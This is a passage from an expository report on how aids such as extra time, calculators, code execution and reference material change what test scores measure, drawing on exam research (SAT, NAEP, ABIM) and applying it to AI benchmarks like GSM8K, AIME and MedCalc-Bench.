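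Researchers need a measure from outside the test to find out what an aided score means. If aided and unaided scores reflect the same skill, they should relate to that measure in the same way. For admissions tests, college grades can serve as the measure. During the 1980s, researchers compared the college grades of students with disabilities with the grades their test scores predicted. For most accommodations, the scores were roughly comparable with those earned without accommodations. The main exception was extra time, which could run to 12 hours on the three-hour SAT. Students who reported learning disabilities later earned lower grades than their scores predicted, and the gap grew with the amount of extra time. Their college grades were in line with their high school grades, which suggests that the longest sittings had inflated their test scores.

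A later study of the SAT by Cahalan, Mandinach and Camara (2002) found the same general pattern, but almost entirely among men. The outside measure can also be flawed. Students with disabilities may earn lower grades because their college gives them too little support, in which case the error is in the grades rather than the test score. In schools, teachers' ratings and class marks are often less reliable than the test they would be used to check.

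The size of an aid's benefit can depend on the scale used to express it. If a hypothetical aid raised one group's success rate from 50% to 75% and another's from 80% to 92.3%, the first group would gain about twice as many percentage points, but the odds of success would roughly triple in both groups.

| | Group with the barrier | Group without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the aid | 50% | 80% |
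| Correct with the aid | 75% | 92.3% |
| Gain in percentage points | 25 | 12.3 |
| Odds of a correct answer, without and with | 1 to 1, then 3 to 1 | 4 to 1, then 12 to 1 |
| Share of errors removed | 50% | 62% |

In percentage points, the group with the barrier gains about twice as much as the group without it, a boost of 12.7 points. There is no boost in odds, because the odds of a correct answer triple in both groups. The group without the barrier gains more if the gain is measured as the share of errors removed.

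The right scale depends on its purpose. Percentage points show how many more questions people will answer correctly, while odds are better for testing whether the aid gives special help to the group with the barrier. In the simplest statistical models of test answers, making every question easier by the same amount for everybody multiplies each person's odds of answering correctly by the same factor. An aid unrelated to the barrier could therefore produce the 12.7-point boost just because one group started lower.

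In Huesman and Frisbie (2000), the measured benefit of extra time on a reading test depended on the comparison group. With extra time, sixth-graders with learning disabilities went from a grade level of 4.60 to 5.21. Pupils without disabilities went from 6.24 to 6.62 in one district and from 8.30 to 8.39 in another. The pupils with learning disabilities therefore gained 0.23 of a grade more than the first district's group and 0.52 more than the second's, and the group that started highest gained least. A better comparison would use pupils without a disability who also start at about 4.60. If they gain as much, extra time helps weak readers in general.

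### Comparing models instead of pupils

An evaluator running this experiment on AI needs models that differ in the suspected access skill but match on the target skill. Suppose a law test gives credit only when the last line of the answer is a single letter, and the evaluator suspects that this rule understates some models' legal knowledge. The aid is a grader that accepts any clear statement of the answer. Models X and Y have equal legal knowledge, but X often breaks the format and Y rarely does.

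If the new grader lifts X from 58% to 74% and Y from 75% to 76%, the boost (X's gain minus Y's) is 15 points. The two models also finish close together, as they should if they know the same law. If both rose by 15 points instead, the format might be lowering every model's score, like a time limit that is too short for everyone, or the grader might be giving credit for vague answers. Reading a sample of the newly credited answers would help distinguish these two explanations.

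Finding X and Y is the hard part, because the evaluator has to match them on legal knowledge, which the faulty test fails to measure. A second law test with a different format would help, but it may have barriers of its own. More capable models also usually know more law and follow instructions better, so it is hard to find a pair that differs in only one of these.

Chance can also make a match look better than it is. A strong model that does unusually badly on the matching test will look equal to a weak model that does unusually well, and the gap will reopen on the next test. Schools can supply hundreds of pupils, but an evaluator may have only a few dozen models, many of them versions of one another. A company may also have trained one model heavily on web search and another hardly at all. The first might then gain more from a search engine because it has had more practice, not because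 it faced a bigger barrier without one.

An evaluator can give the same model the same questions many times, with and without the aid, because a model with fixed weights carries nothing over between runs unless the harness stores it. The evaluator can also vary the demands of the task instead of the test taker. Pupils, by contrast, remember the first sitting, so researchers need two versions of the test or a long wait. In a study by Johnson (2000), pupils who retook a maths test under standard conditions one to three weeks later gained 2.29 points.

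### Auxiliary task demands

Hu and Frank did this in *Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models* (2024). An auxiliary task demand is something a task requires besides the ability under study, which is close to what exam researchers call a demand on access skills. Millière and Rathkopf describe the grammar part of the work in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024).

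Researchers used two methods to test whether a model is sensitive to grammatical rules such as subject-verb agreement. In the first, they showed it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked it to answer 1 or 2 to indicate which was the better English sentence. In the second, they asked no question. A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, so they checked whether it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

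The two methods gave different results, and the direct comparison often gave better ones. To answer the question, a model has to understand a request for a judgement about language and match its choice to a number. Neither skill is part of sensitivity to agreement. According to the paper's title, these demands mask the abilities of smaller models in particular, so the result is a kind of differential boost in which small models are the group facing the barrier. Smaller models also tend to start with lower scores, so the problem of scale applies here too.

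The models in that study are now far behind the best ones, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful, but it supports a different claim. A higher probability for "has" shows that a model registers the rule, but not that it could proofread a letter, a task for which answering questions about sentences would be a target skill.

Comparisons between models and people can be misleading if the two face different demands. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people beat language models at subject–verb agreement in sentences with nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no guidance. When he put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. The examples may have taught the models something, but the people had also been trained, so the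 second comparison was fairer.

A dispute about analogy puzzles is closer to the question of tools. In one type of puzzle, ABC becomes ABE and the solver must change MNO in the same way. The last letter moves forward two places, so the answer is MNQ. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) reported that language models could match or beat the average person on puzzles including this type. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then shuffled the alphabet, so that solvers had to use an unfamiliar letter order, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

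Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles also require counting positions in the new alphabet, which models of the time did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. On this view, code execution removes a demand that the puzzles aren't meant to test, much as having the questions read aloud does on a maths test. People also have to keep track of positions, but they may find it easier because they can look back at the printed alphabet.

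### Can any failure be excused?

These disputes rest on a distinction between performance, what a system does on a test, and competence, its underlying ability. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, and the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied it to comparisons between people and machines in 2020. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) summarizes his point as a warning that differences in how people and machines take a test may keep performance from reflecting competence.

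Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet the standard for success under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite having it because of panic. They think AI researchers are alert to the first possibility but neglect the second. They call this neglect "auxiliary oversight", the tendency to assume that a model lacks an ability if it fails a test of that ability.

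They describe two causes of such failures besides task demands. One is a limit on computation, such as a cap on how much working the model may write out. The other is interference inside the model. For example, researchers trained a small network to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. They found that it had formed a general method, but answers it had memorized earlier still interfered. Its test scores improved fully only after further training removed those memorized answers.

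A model's defenders could keep expanding what they mean by "ideal conditions" until no result counted against the model. For example, they could blame its failure at analogies on poor counting, and if it still failed with a tool that counts, they could blame the tool's instructions.

Millière and Rathkopf, discussing the grammar example, give two conditions that limit this. The demand must actually lower performance, and it must be conceptually independent of the ability in question. An experiment can settle whether the demand lowers performance, but whether it is independent of the ability depends on what the evaluator decided the score should reflect, which is Phillips's second question. Someone who thinks that following an unfamiliar order is part of reasoning by analogy won't accept difficulty with counting as an excuse, whatever the experiment shows.

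In the shuffled-alphabet case, an evaluator could give the model a tool that only returns a letter's position. A full Python interpreter would help too much, since the model might write a program that tries rules until one fits. If the model succeeds again with the narrow tool, counting was at least part of the problem. If counting is the problem, the model should also fail at counting in tasks without analogies and do better on shuffled puzzles that need less counting. If neither is true and the tool doesn't help, the counting excuse fails, and anyone who offers another should have to test it in the same way.

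Looking inside the model can provide evidence that doesn't depend on its answers, as it did with the network that added numbers. Millière and Rathkopf recommend such work, but they warn that what looks like a mechanism in a network may contribute little to what the network does.

Even if an explanation for a model's failure passes all these tests, it supports only the claim that the model has the competence being tested. Customers who buy the model without a counting tool will still get the failures. Before running a test, evaluators should write down the suspected demand, the aid and the result that would count against their explanation. Looking for auxiliary demands only when a favoured model fails gives that model help its rivals don't get.

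## Calculators and the design of questions

The average gain from using a tool on a test can hide large differences between questions. A calculator lets pupils answer some maths questions with almost no thought, but is useless on others. Suppose a test asks which is larger, 7.1 or √50. A pupil without a calculator has to think of squaring both numbers and then find that 7.1² is 50.41, so 7.1 is larger. A pupil with a calculator presses the square root key and reads 7.07. But if the test asks why a triangle can't have two right angles, the calculator doesn't help. An examiner who allows calculators therefore has to go through the questions one at a time.

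### Effects on individual questions

The SAT first allowed calculators in 1994. *Optional Use of Calculators on a Mathematical Test* (Lawrence and Dorans, 1994) reported two studies of how this affected its maths questions. The first used data from 46,637 students with calculators and 45,765 without. Some questions measured quite different skills under the two rules, which made them unsuitable for a test that permits calculators. The question about √50 would probably have the same problem, because a calculator changes it from a test of whether a pupil can compare two numbers by reasoning into a test of whether they can find the square root key.

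Such questions can be rare if the designers plan for calculators. Morgan and Stevens (1991), in *Experimental Study of the Effects of Calculator Use on the Advanced Placement Calculus Examinations*, gave trial exams to nearly 7,000 students at more than 400 high schools. They wrote the first section so that nobody would need a calculator, but let about half the students use one. Calculators substantially improved performance on only 3 of the 40 questions. The designers had judged most of the questions correctly, but they needed the experiment to find the other three.

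Results on the first section were also more consistent when students had no calculators, meaning that students who did well on some questions were more likely to do well on the others. This may be because students also differ in how well they use a calculator. The second section, which required a calculator, was harder for female students than the researchers would have expected from the first. So requiring a tool can create a barrier even when everyone has it.

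Students with graphing calculators, or ones that could take derivatives, did better on both sections than students with ordinary scientific calculators. The first section was designed not to need a calculator, so part of the gap probably reflects differences between the students rather than their calculators. *Calculator Access, Use, and Type in Relation to Performance on the SAT I* (Scheuneman, Camara and colleagues, 2002) found small but statistically significant differences in favour of calculator users. Here too, students who own a good calculator, bring it and know when to use it may simply be better at maths.

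When the GRE's makers planned to add a calculator, they had already tried out a stock of questions on students who didn't have one, so their difficulty estimates might be wrong. Bridgeman, Cline and Levin (2008), in *Effects of Calculator Availability on GRE Quantitative Questions*, concluded that most questions needed no adjustment. For those likely to be affected, they concluded that raising the expected percentage of correct answers by about four points (from 60% to 64%, for example) would be enough.

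A later account of this work by Bridgeman, Cline and Levin (2014) adds that students who used a calculator generally answered the sensitive questions faster. On a timed test, students can spend the time saved on other questions, so an aid can matter even when it barely changes how many of them answer a given question correctly. In this case, however, overall scores hardly changed.

Attali (2014), in *Calculator Use on the GRE revised General Test Quantitative Reasoning Measure*, found that among people with the same total score, those who used the calculator on a question were more likely to get it right. This was true of most questions, especially the easier ones. Attali compared people who chose to use the calculator with people who chose not to, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with that of Bridgeman and colleagues, who were interested in the effect of making one available. People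 who use the calculator have often already worked out what to calculate, so they may have been more likely to answer correctly anyway. The calculator may also prevent slips on easy questions, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

### Questions that link two versions of a test

Testing companies regularly write new versions of their exams, and these differ in difficulty. To put scores from two versions on one scale, a company can give both groups of candidates a shared set of questions, known as an anchor. If one group does better on the anchor, statisticians infer that the group is more able and adjust for that when they compare the two versions.

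A change in the calculator rule can invalidate this inference. Suppose two equally able groups take different versions of a 60-question test that share 20 anchor questions. The first group works without calculators and averages 40 marks, 12 of them on the anchor questions. The second group uses calculators and averages 42 marks, 14 of them on the anchor questions. Since the groups are equally able, a 42 on the new version is equivalent to a 40 on the old one.

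A statistician who overlooks the calculators will see that the second group is ahead by 2 marks in 20 on identical questions, and will expect it to score about 46 on the old 60-question version, 6 marks more than the first group. The statistician will then treat a 42 on the new version as worth a 46 on the old one, which gives a typical student in the second group six marks too many.

In their second study, Lawrence and Dorans examined score linking with 1,900 high school juniors who had calculators and 1,860 who did not. Calculators sometimes made questions easier, so the researchers concluded that both groups must answer the anchor questions under the same calculator rule. They suggested a special linking study to work out the adjustment when an exam changes its rule.

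Designers of AI benchmarks need the same care when they replace old questions. If they keep 100 questions to connect the old results with the new ones, models have to answer those 100 under the same tool rule both times. Otherwise, a model released after the designers allowed code execution may look more capable than it is.

### One rule for the whole test

Some testing bodies avoid these complications by setting a single rule. Utah's 2025–26 policy, quoted in Jordan School District's *RISE Calculator and Visual Representation Accommodation Reminders* (2026), bans calculators and printed computation tables from the whole maths test in grades 3 to 5, because using one "violates the construct of the test". If a school provides one anyway, it must report the test as modified. The pupil then gets a score of non-proficient and doesn't count as having taken part.

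The digital SAT has moved to the opposite rule, with a single maths section that allows calculators throughout. The paper test that students first took in 2015–16 had separately timed maths portions, one without calculators and one with them. According to College Board's *Digital SAT Suite of Assessments Technical Manual* (2024), the change reflects how people use calculators in schools and in the real world, and it makes the test easier to run, since staff no longer have to time two portions with different rules.

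The first reason concerns the construct the test is meant to measure. If the score should show whether students are ready for college courses in which everyone has a calculator, a ban would test something those courses don't require. The second reason is convenience, but banning calculators throughout the test would be just as convenient. Because students can use a calculator throughout, no question on the SAT can show that they are able to calculate without one. It is reasonable to leave that skill untested at age 17, but Utah's policy treats it as central for 8-year-olds.

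The College Board's *SAT Calculator Policy* allows calculators but tells students that some questions are better done without one. It also bars calculators that can do algebra, such as factoring an expression or solving an equation exactly, because they can interfere with measuring the abilities the SAT tests. The College Board allows those calculators on its Advanced Placement exams, where it says they don't cause the same problem.

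### NAEP's separate blocks

NAEP instead allows calculators in about a third of its maths test and uses the rest to measure what pupils can do without one. Each pupil gets two blocks of questions, and different pupils get different blocks, so the national results can cover both kinds of skill even though no pupil answers every question.

Within the calculator blocks, the designers also class each question by how much a calculator helps. The definitions appear in NCES's *What Does the NAEP Mathematics Assessment Measure?*, which the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) last updated in October 2025:

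- On a calculator-active question, a calculator is necessary or very helpful.
- On a calculator-neutral question, pupils don't need a calculator but some might choose to use one.
- On a calculator-inactive question, the solution neither requires nor suggests a calculator.

Identifying a geometric shape is calculator inactive, a simple sum is neutral, and a problem with large numbers is usually active. When a test mixes these types of question, pupils have to decide for themselves when the calculator is worth using, as they would outside a test.

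Schools could leave pupils with disabilities out of NAEP if their education plans called for a calculator throughout. In 2011, NCES tried giving these pupils booklets made up of two calculator blocks. The trial included 892 eighth-graders in 17 states who would otherwise have missed the test. Gribben and Diaz evaluated the results in a 2013 report that the National Assessment Governing Board included in its committee papers.

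| | Pupils excluded in 2011 | Excluded if the calculator booklets had counted | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.5% | 2.0% | −0.3 points |
| Maryland | 6.3% | 2.7% | −2.1 points |
| Oklahoma | 9.8% | 3.3% | −3.5 points |

The averages fell because the extra pupils scored below average. Oklahoma's official average for public schools had risen from 275.7 in 2009 to 279.2 in 2011, a statistically significant gain. Including the extra pupils lowered the 2011 average to 276.0, which reduced the gain to 0.3 points. But that comparison is unfair because the 2009 average had also left out similar pupils. When Gribben and Diaz adjusted the 2009 figure for them, the gain was 1.8 points, which could have been chance.

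NCES and its contractors worried more about what the booklets left out. The framework lists 101 objectives for eighth-grade maths. The full test covered 80 of them, but the calculator blocks covered only 39 and had no questions that tested computational skill. Pupils who took the booklets were taking a real part of NAEP under its ordinary rules, but their scores covered a narrower range of maths than other pupils' scores did. In May 2012 the staff involved generally thought the booklets weren't workable for 2013.

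NCES still approved the booklets for 2013, but it added blocks that other pupils took without calculators. Pupils given these booklets could use calculators on the added blocks, and NCES planned to drop from the analysis any question whose objective prohibits a calculator. The booklets then covered more of the framework but still did not measure computation.

Gribben and Diaz suggest that providing a calculator should have little effect on how pupils with disabilities perform. The study pupils in public schools, who had calculators, averaged 237.8 on NAEP. Pupils who used calculators on their state tests but took NAEP without the accommodation averaged between 235.7 and 240.9, depending on which blocks they got. But nobody assigned pupils to these groups at random. The study pupils were more likely to need several other accommodations and slightly more likely to be two or more years behind,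 so a calculator could have helped them and still left them level with the comparison group.

The study pupils got 16.6% of the calculator-active questions right, and between 30% and 33% of the others. Pupils without disabilities who also had two calculator blocks got 43.4% of the active questions right and about 51% of the others. Both groups had calculators, yet both did worst on the questions where calculators help most, and the gap between them was widest there. Pupils have to know which calculation a question needs before a calculator can help them.

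NAEP has kept its separate blocks in the framework it introduced this year. According to the National Assessment Governing Board's *Assessment and Item Specifications for the 2026 NAEP Mathematics Assessment* (2021), pupils get an on-screen calculator only in the calculator blocks: a four-function calculator in grade 4, a scientific calculator in grade 8 and a graphing calculator in grade 12. Question writers cannot allow a calculator on questions about computational fluency, but they can allow one on multi-step problems with a real-world setting, where arithmetic slips would otherwise make the score a less reliable measure of the intended skill.

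### Arithmetic in AI maths tests

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe et al., 2021) made the same separation for AI models. It introduced GSM8K, an early maths benchmark of about 8,500 school-level word problems that each take two to eight steps to solve. Language models of the time often chose the right steps but got the arithmetic wrong, so Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator to make the scores depend more on reasoning.

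The models used the calculator while writing their answers. In the training examples, the researchers had marked each calculation in a fixed format, which the models learned to copy. When a model wrote a marked calculation and reached the equals sign, a program worked out the result and inserted it. The model had to decide what to calculate, but it didn't have to predict the digits of the result. On the theatre problem from the start of this report, a model that wrote 347 × 18 would get 6,246 back, but one that mistakenly wrote 347 × 12 would get 4,164 and go on to a wrong answer.

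Other benchmarks borrow questions from exams that ban calculators. One of the most popular is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a three-hour high school competition with 15 questions, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Bean and colleagues point out that examiners who ban calculators choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on these questions is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle larger numbers. The easy numbers are meant to let pupils spend their time on the mathematics, and they serve that purpose well. They leave a gap in coverage only when someone treats the score as a measure of general mathematical ability.

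In 2025 several companies published results on that year's AIME both with and without code execution.

| Model | Without tools | With code execution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 88.9% | 98.4% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 92.7% | 99.5% |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 94.6% | 99.6% |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.0% | 100% |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0% | 100% |

The two versions of the AIME each year have 30 questions between them, so the gains range from about one and a half questions to about four. The numbers in AIME questions are easy to work with, and code execution offers much more than a calculator, so the gains aren't good evidence that these models were still weak at arithmetic. Many of the questions ask how many numbers or arrangements meet some condition, and a program can often try every case and count. A pupil has to find a clever argument because there isn't time to check thousands of cases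 by hand. A model with a Python interpreter can skip the argument, and it can also load software that does algebra, like the calculators that the SAT bars. The gain therefore includes help with the reasoning that the exam is meant to test, as well as help with arithmetic, which it isn't meant to test.

The AIME soon stopped being useful for this comparison. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had answered every question on the 2025 exam correctly without tools, so running code could not raise its score.

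A model that scores perfectly on questions with easy numbers may still be weak at arithmetic. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 got only 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right. Models that write out long working before answering do far better, but even a small error rate adds up over a long calculation. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the school method takes 400 single-digit multiplications, plus adding and carrying. If a model gets each one right 99.9% of the time and never checks its work, it will get all 400 right only 67% of the time (0.999⁴⁰⁰). At 99.99% per step the figure rises to 96%, but it falls to 78% for two 50-digit numbers, which take 2,500 steps. Checking can raise a model's chances but takes more working, whereas a computer program gets the exact answer in a fraction of a second.

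The weakness therefore depends on how long the calculation is. It probably no longer matters much for the best models on most questions that people write for other people. It could still matter in accounting or engineering, where the numbers aren't chosen to be short, so evaluations of such work need questions with realistic numbers.

### Tagging six questions

NAEP's three classes are easy to apply to code execution. Suppose an evaluator wants to claim that a model can reason through maths problems, which makes arithmetic an access skill and choosing a method a target skill. The evaluator tags six questions before the test, then has a small model answer each one 100 times with code execution and 100 times without. The results below are invented.

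| Question | What code can do | Tag | Correct without code | Correct with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Why is the product of three consecutive whole numbers always divisible by 6? | Check some examples | Inactive | 82% | 81% |
| 2. A taxi charges $4 plus $3 a mile. What does a 7-mile ride cost? | Do an easy sum | Neutral | 100% | 100% |
| 3. A factory makes 48,317 bolts a day, each weighing 23.86 grams. How many kilograms of bolts does it make in 365 days? | Do the multiplication | Active | 64% | 99% |
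| 4. How many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5? | Test all 1,000 numbers | Active | 71% | 100% |
| 5. What is the remainder when 3¹⁰⁰ is divided by 7? | Work out the whole power and divide | Active | 88% | 100% |
| 6. If you keep adding 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ and so on, does the total ever pass 100? | Add up the early terms | Inactive | 90% | 84% |

Questions 3, 4 and 5 all have the same tag, but code helps with them in different ways. On question 3, the model still has to work out that it should multiply three numbers and convert grams to kilograms, and the program only does the arithmetic. On question 4, someone working by hand would count the multiples of 2, 3 and 5, subtract them, and correct for numbers such as 30 that belong to more than one group, which gives 266. A program gets 266 by checking each number in turn, without the idea that the question was written to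 test. On question 5, the remainders of the powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so 3¹⁰⁰ leaves the same remainder as 3⁴, which is 4, but a program can find this remainder without using the pattern.

Running code can also lead a model to the wrong answer. The total in question 6 eventually passes 100, and any other number, but it grows extremely slowly. The first million terms add up to about 14.4, and the next million add only 0.7. A model that runs a short program and relies on the output may conclude that the total levels off.

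The average score is 82.5% without code and 94% with it. Question 3 contributes 5.8 points of that 11.5-point gain, questions 4 and 5 contribute 6.8, and questions 1 and 6 subtract about 1.2. So more than half of the gain comes from questions 4 and 5, where the program replaced a target skill. If the evaluator counts the result with code for question 3 and the results without code for the rest, the average is 88.3%, almost 6 points from either simple average. The 88.3% figure is the best estimate here of how well the model reasons when arithmetic doesn't get in the way.

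The evaluator could get the same figure more directly by copying NAEP, with question 3 in a block that allows code and questions 4 and 5 in one that doesn't. The evaluator could also rewrite the questions. Question 4 could ask how many whole numbers from 1 to 30n are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, for any whole number n. The answer is 8n. A program can count the cases for n = 1, 2 and 3, but the model then has to spot the pattern, and explain it if the question asks for a proof. If the claim were instead that the system gets right answers to maths problems by any means, the evaluator could leave the questions as they are and allow code throughout, as the SAT does with calculators.

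Tags made in advance are predictions, and the three surprises in the AP Calculus experiment show why they should be checked against results. The right tag also depends on the tool and the model. Question 5 is active for a model with Python, but a pocket calculator would show 3¹⁰⁰ as roughly 5.15 × 10⁴⁷, which has too few digits for finding a remainder. Question 3 would have been active for nearly any model in 2021, but a strong current model would probably get it right with or without the tool, which makes it neutral. An evaluator who reuses the questions next year should run them again with and without the tool before relying on the old tags.

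## Reference material in exams and in AI benchmarks

A reference book helps only candidates who can find the right page and use what is on it. Looking things up also takes time, so an open-book exam might end up measuring how fast people search. The best evidence on this comes from a randomized trial with doctors.

### Doctors with an online reference

The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certifies specialists in the United States, who must keep passing assessments to stay certified. According to Lipner (2018), in *Physician Driven Change*, thousands of doctors told the board that they wanted its assessments to be closer to their daily work. One suggestion was to allow the references they use with patients.

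The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) tested an open-book exam in 2016. Lipner, Brossman and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics*, randomly assigned 825 doctors to a closed-book or open-book exam, with either the usual time or extra time. The open-book groups could consult UpToDate, an online medical reference. According to I.M. Matters' *‘Open-book’ format does not appear to affect MOC test performance* (2017), everyone answered the same 120 questions, the extra time was 15 minutes, and the results didn't count towards certification.

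Doctors with access to UpToDate took an average of 110.3 seconds per question, compared with 79.2 seconds for those without it. Over 120 questions, that is about 3 hours 41 minutes instead of 2 hours 38 minutes. The doctors with access opened UpToDate on 45% of the questions. If all the extra time went on those questions, each took a little over a minute longer.

The questions also separated strong candidates from weak ones slightly better with the reference. Average discrimination, the test designers' term for this separation, rose from 0.34 to 0.39. On one common version of this scale, that means a doctor one standard deviation more able than another has 1.48 times the other's odds of answering correctly, up from 1.40 times. If the reference had let weaker doctors look up everything they didn't know, discrimination would have fallen.

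When it announced the results, ABIM (2017) gave no average marks but expected the open-book format to have little effect on the pass rate. The average mark can change even if the pass rate stays the same.

Lipner and colleagues concluded that the exam measured the same thing in both formats because they found one strong dimension in the answers, meaning that doctors who did well on some questions tended to do well on the rest. But two exams can each have one strong dimension and still measure different things. An outside measure, such as how well the doctors treated patients, would provide better evidence.

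The time limit may be one reason knowledge still mattered. A doctor who knew most of the answers could spend several minutes looking up the rest, but one who looked up everything would run out of time. In a survey after the exam, only 54% of respondents said they had enough time to look things up.

The trial had some limits. The doctors were volunteers with nothing at stake, and they could use only one reference. ABIM employed three of the four main researchers, and it had announced its plan for open-book exams five months before the results came out. Unlike most tests of the interaction hypothesis, the trial had no group that faced a particular barrier, so it can't show who needs a reference most.

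In an accompanying editorial, Steven Weinberger, a former head of the American College of Physicians, questioned whether discrimination was the right goal. He wanted recertification to find important gaps in a doctor's knowledge and help close them. Medscape's *MOC* (2017) noted that he had received royalties from UpToDate.

ABIM now uses two kinds of open-book assessment. Doctors who take the traditional exam every ten years can use UpToDate, according to *All You Need to Know for the Internal Medicine Maintenance of Certification*, a guide from the test-preparation company Rosh Review. Doctors can instead answer 30 questions every three months for five years, at home and with any resource except another person. In 2026, 85% of doctors who were due for an assessment chose this option, according to ABIM's *News and Notes* (2026).

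The home assessment allows five minutes per question, plus a bank of 30 extra minutes a year. Five minutes is almost three times as long as doctors took per open-book question in the trial. The board lets doctors consult sources, but ABIM's *FAQs* describe the assessment as covering knowledge that a doctor typically wouldn't need to research extensively in daily practice.

### Which questions become easier

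Reference material might help much more with some questions than with others. In 2019, 320 second-year medical students at Imperial College London took a closed-book exam in basic science. The next year's 337 students took theirs at home because of the pandemic, unsupervised and free to use the internet. *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains* (Davies, McLean and colleagues, 2021) compared the results on the 128 multiple-choice questions in each exam.

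The average mark rose from 72.1% to 85.7%. The researchers had expected the biggest gains on questions that only asked for a fact, since facts are easy to look up, but those questions gained only slightly more than the others.

| Question asks students to | Closed book, 2019 | Open book, 2020 | Gain in percentage points | Odds of a right answer multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact | 73.0% | 88.7% | 15.7 | 2.9 |
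| Understand or apply an idea | 70.4% | 84.4% | 14.0 | 2.3 |

This is weak evidence that the internet helps more with facts. Davies and colleagues treated every student's answer to every question as a separate piece of evidence in their statistical model, which made the result look precise. But the two exams had only 16 questions in common, and some were much harder than others. If each question counts as a single observation, the 1.7-point difference between the two gains has a standard error of about 4 points, so the difference could easily depend on which questions the examiners happened to write.

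The overall gain is too large to dismiss in this way, but the internet may not be its only cause. The 2020 students were a different group, had six weeks to prepare for the new format and could have shared answers. Davies and colleagues give some reasons to consider the two years comparable. The school selected and taught both groups in the same way, and examiners who judged each exam's difficulty separately set the same pass mark. Each student also got the questions in a different order, which made sharing answers harder.

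The same school made its final-year exam open book in 2020, and the median mark did not change from the previous year. That exam tests clinical reasoning more than basic science, so the effect of a reference seems to depend a lot on the exam.

Davies and colleagues advise examiners to treat each open-book question as a search task and to try searching for the answer themselves. An examiner can make the search harder by leaving out the obvious search terms, for example by giving a patient's haemoglobin level instead of saying the patient is anaemic. This probably hinders current AI models less, because they can usually work out the missing term.

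In *Comparing open-book and closed-book examinations*, Durning, Dong and colleagues (2016) reviewed 37 studies found in searches up to June 2013. Students tended to do better in closed-book exams, particularly when they had prepared more for the closed-book exam. They also seemed to take longer over open-book exams. The reviewers didn't think the evidence justified using only one format.

In *Open-book exams*, a summary for the English exam board AQA, Quentin (2022) adds that many students in these studies had little experience of the format. To leave time for searching, examiners may also have to set fewer questions, which can make scores less reliable.

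The findings about preparation don't apply to AI. Students may revise less for an open-book exam, but a model with fixed weights has the same knowledge whatever the evaluator allows. If the evaluator changes nothing else, this makes it easier to attribute a change in the model's score to the reference material.

### Any source, one source or a supplied extract

Professional exams also differ in how much searching they leave to the candidate. The American Translators Association allows almost any source. Its *Guidelines for All Exams* permit any printed material, most resources stored on the candidate's computer, and approved websites, but prohibit machine translation, AI tools that translate, and forums where someone else could help.

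ATA also limits how candidates use the sources it allows. They may type a term into a search engine to check its spelling or usage, but ATA's *Online resources that are permitted during the exam* forbids them to click any of the results. They may look up a spelling but may not run a spellchecker. ATA's *The what and why of certification exam conditions* explains that the association considers spelling and grammar fundamental skills for a translator. Allowing lookups while banning spellcheckers is consistent, because a translator who looks up a word has already noticed that it might be wrong, whereas a spellchecker flags possible errors the translator may have missed.

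The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) instead bans candidates' own books and notes and gives them one main source, a searchable on-screen handbook (*Examinee Guide*, 2026). Some exams add design codes or other standards, which NCEES lists in advance. Candidates may bring an approved calculator and can study the current handbook before the exam.

With a single handbook, all candidates have the same information, and question writers know exactly what they can look up. Candidates can also learn beforehand where to find things in it, so differences in search skill should matter less than they would with an unfamiliar source. They still have to recognize which formula a problem needs.

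The new US bar exam, introduced in July 2026, often supplies the relevant law along with the question. Of these exams, it specifies most precisely what candidates must remember. The *NextGen UBE Blueprint* (National Conference of Bar Examiners, 2025) puts a star next to the topics that candidates must know from memory. For other topics, the examiners may supply the law. If they don't, candidates need to remember enough to recognize that the topic is relevant to the case.

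This separates recognizing which area of law governs from producing the rule, two steps that also appeared in the earlier legal research example. Lawyers can look up the details of an issue, but only if they recognize that the case raises it.

The exam supplies material mainly in two parts. Performance tasks, which make up 30% of the score, always come with a client file and a library of legal sources. Sets of linked questions make up another 21% and may include statutes or court opinions. Standalone multiple-choice questions on the core subjects make up the remaining 49%.

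The rule for a subject can also change. Until February 2028, family law will appear only in questions that supply the law. From July 2028, it will be one of the core subjects that candidates are expected to know. Shortly before the first sitting, NCBE confirmed that it had not changed the exam's policies or content (NCBE's *Refreshed NextGen Examinees’ Guide Published* (2026)).

| Exam | Material candidates may use | What they still have to do | Closest AI equivalent |
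|---|---|---|---|
| ATA translation exam | Printed sources, most stored files and listed websites | Notice a doubt, choose a source and judge what it says | Web search with some sites and tools blocked |
| NCEES engineering exams | One searchable handbook, sometimes with standards | Recognize which formula applies and find it | Search within a fixed collection |
| Bar exam performance tasks | A supplied file and library | Pick out what matters and apply it | Reference text in the prompt |

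A model with web search might also find the test's answers, which is much less likely with a fixed collection or a supplied extract. But a supplied extract leaves most of the searching untested.

### Supplying the formula on MedCalc-Bench

MedCalc-Bench tests whether language models can do the calculations that doctors use to estimate risks, choose doses and classify patients. It covers 55 medical calculators, and each question describes a patient and asks for a result. For calculators that use an equation, the answer must be within 5% of the reference value.

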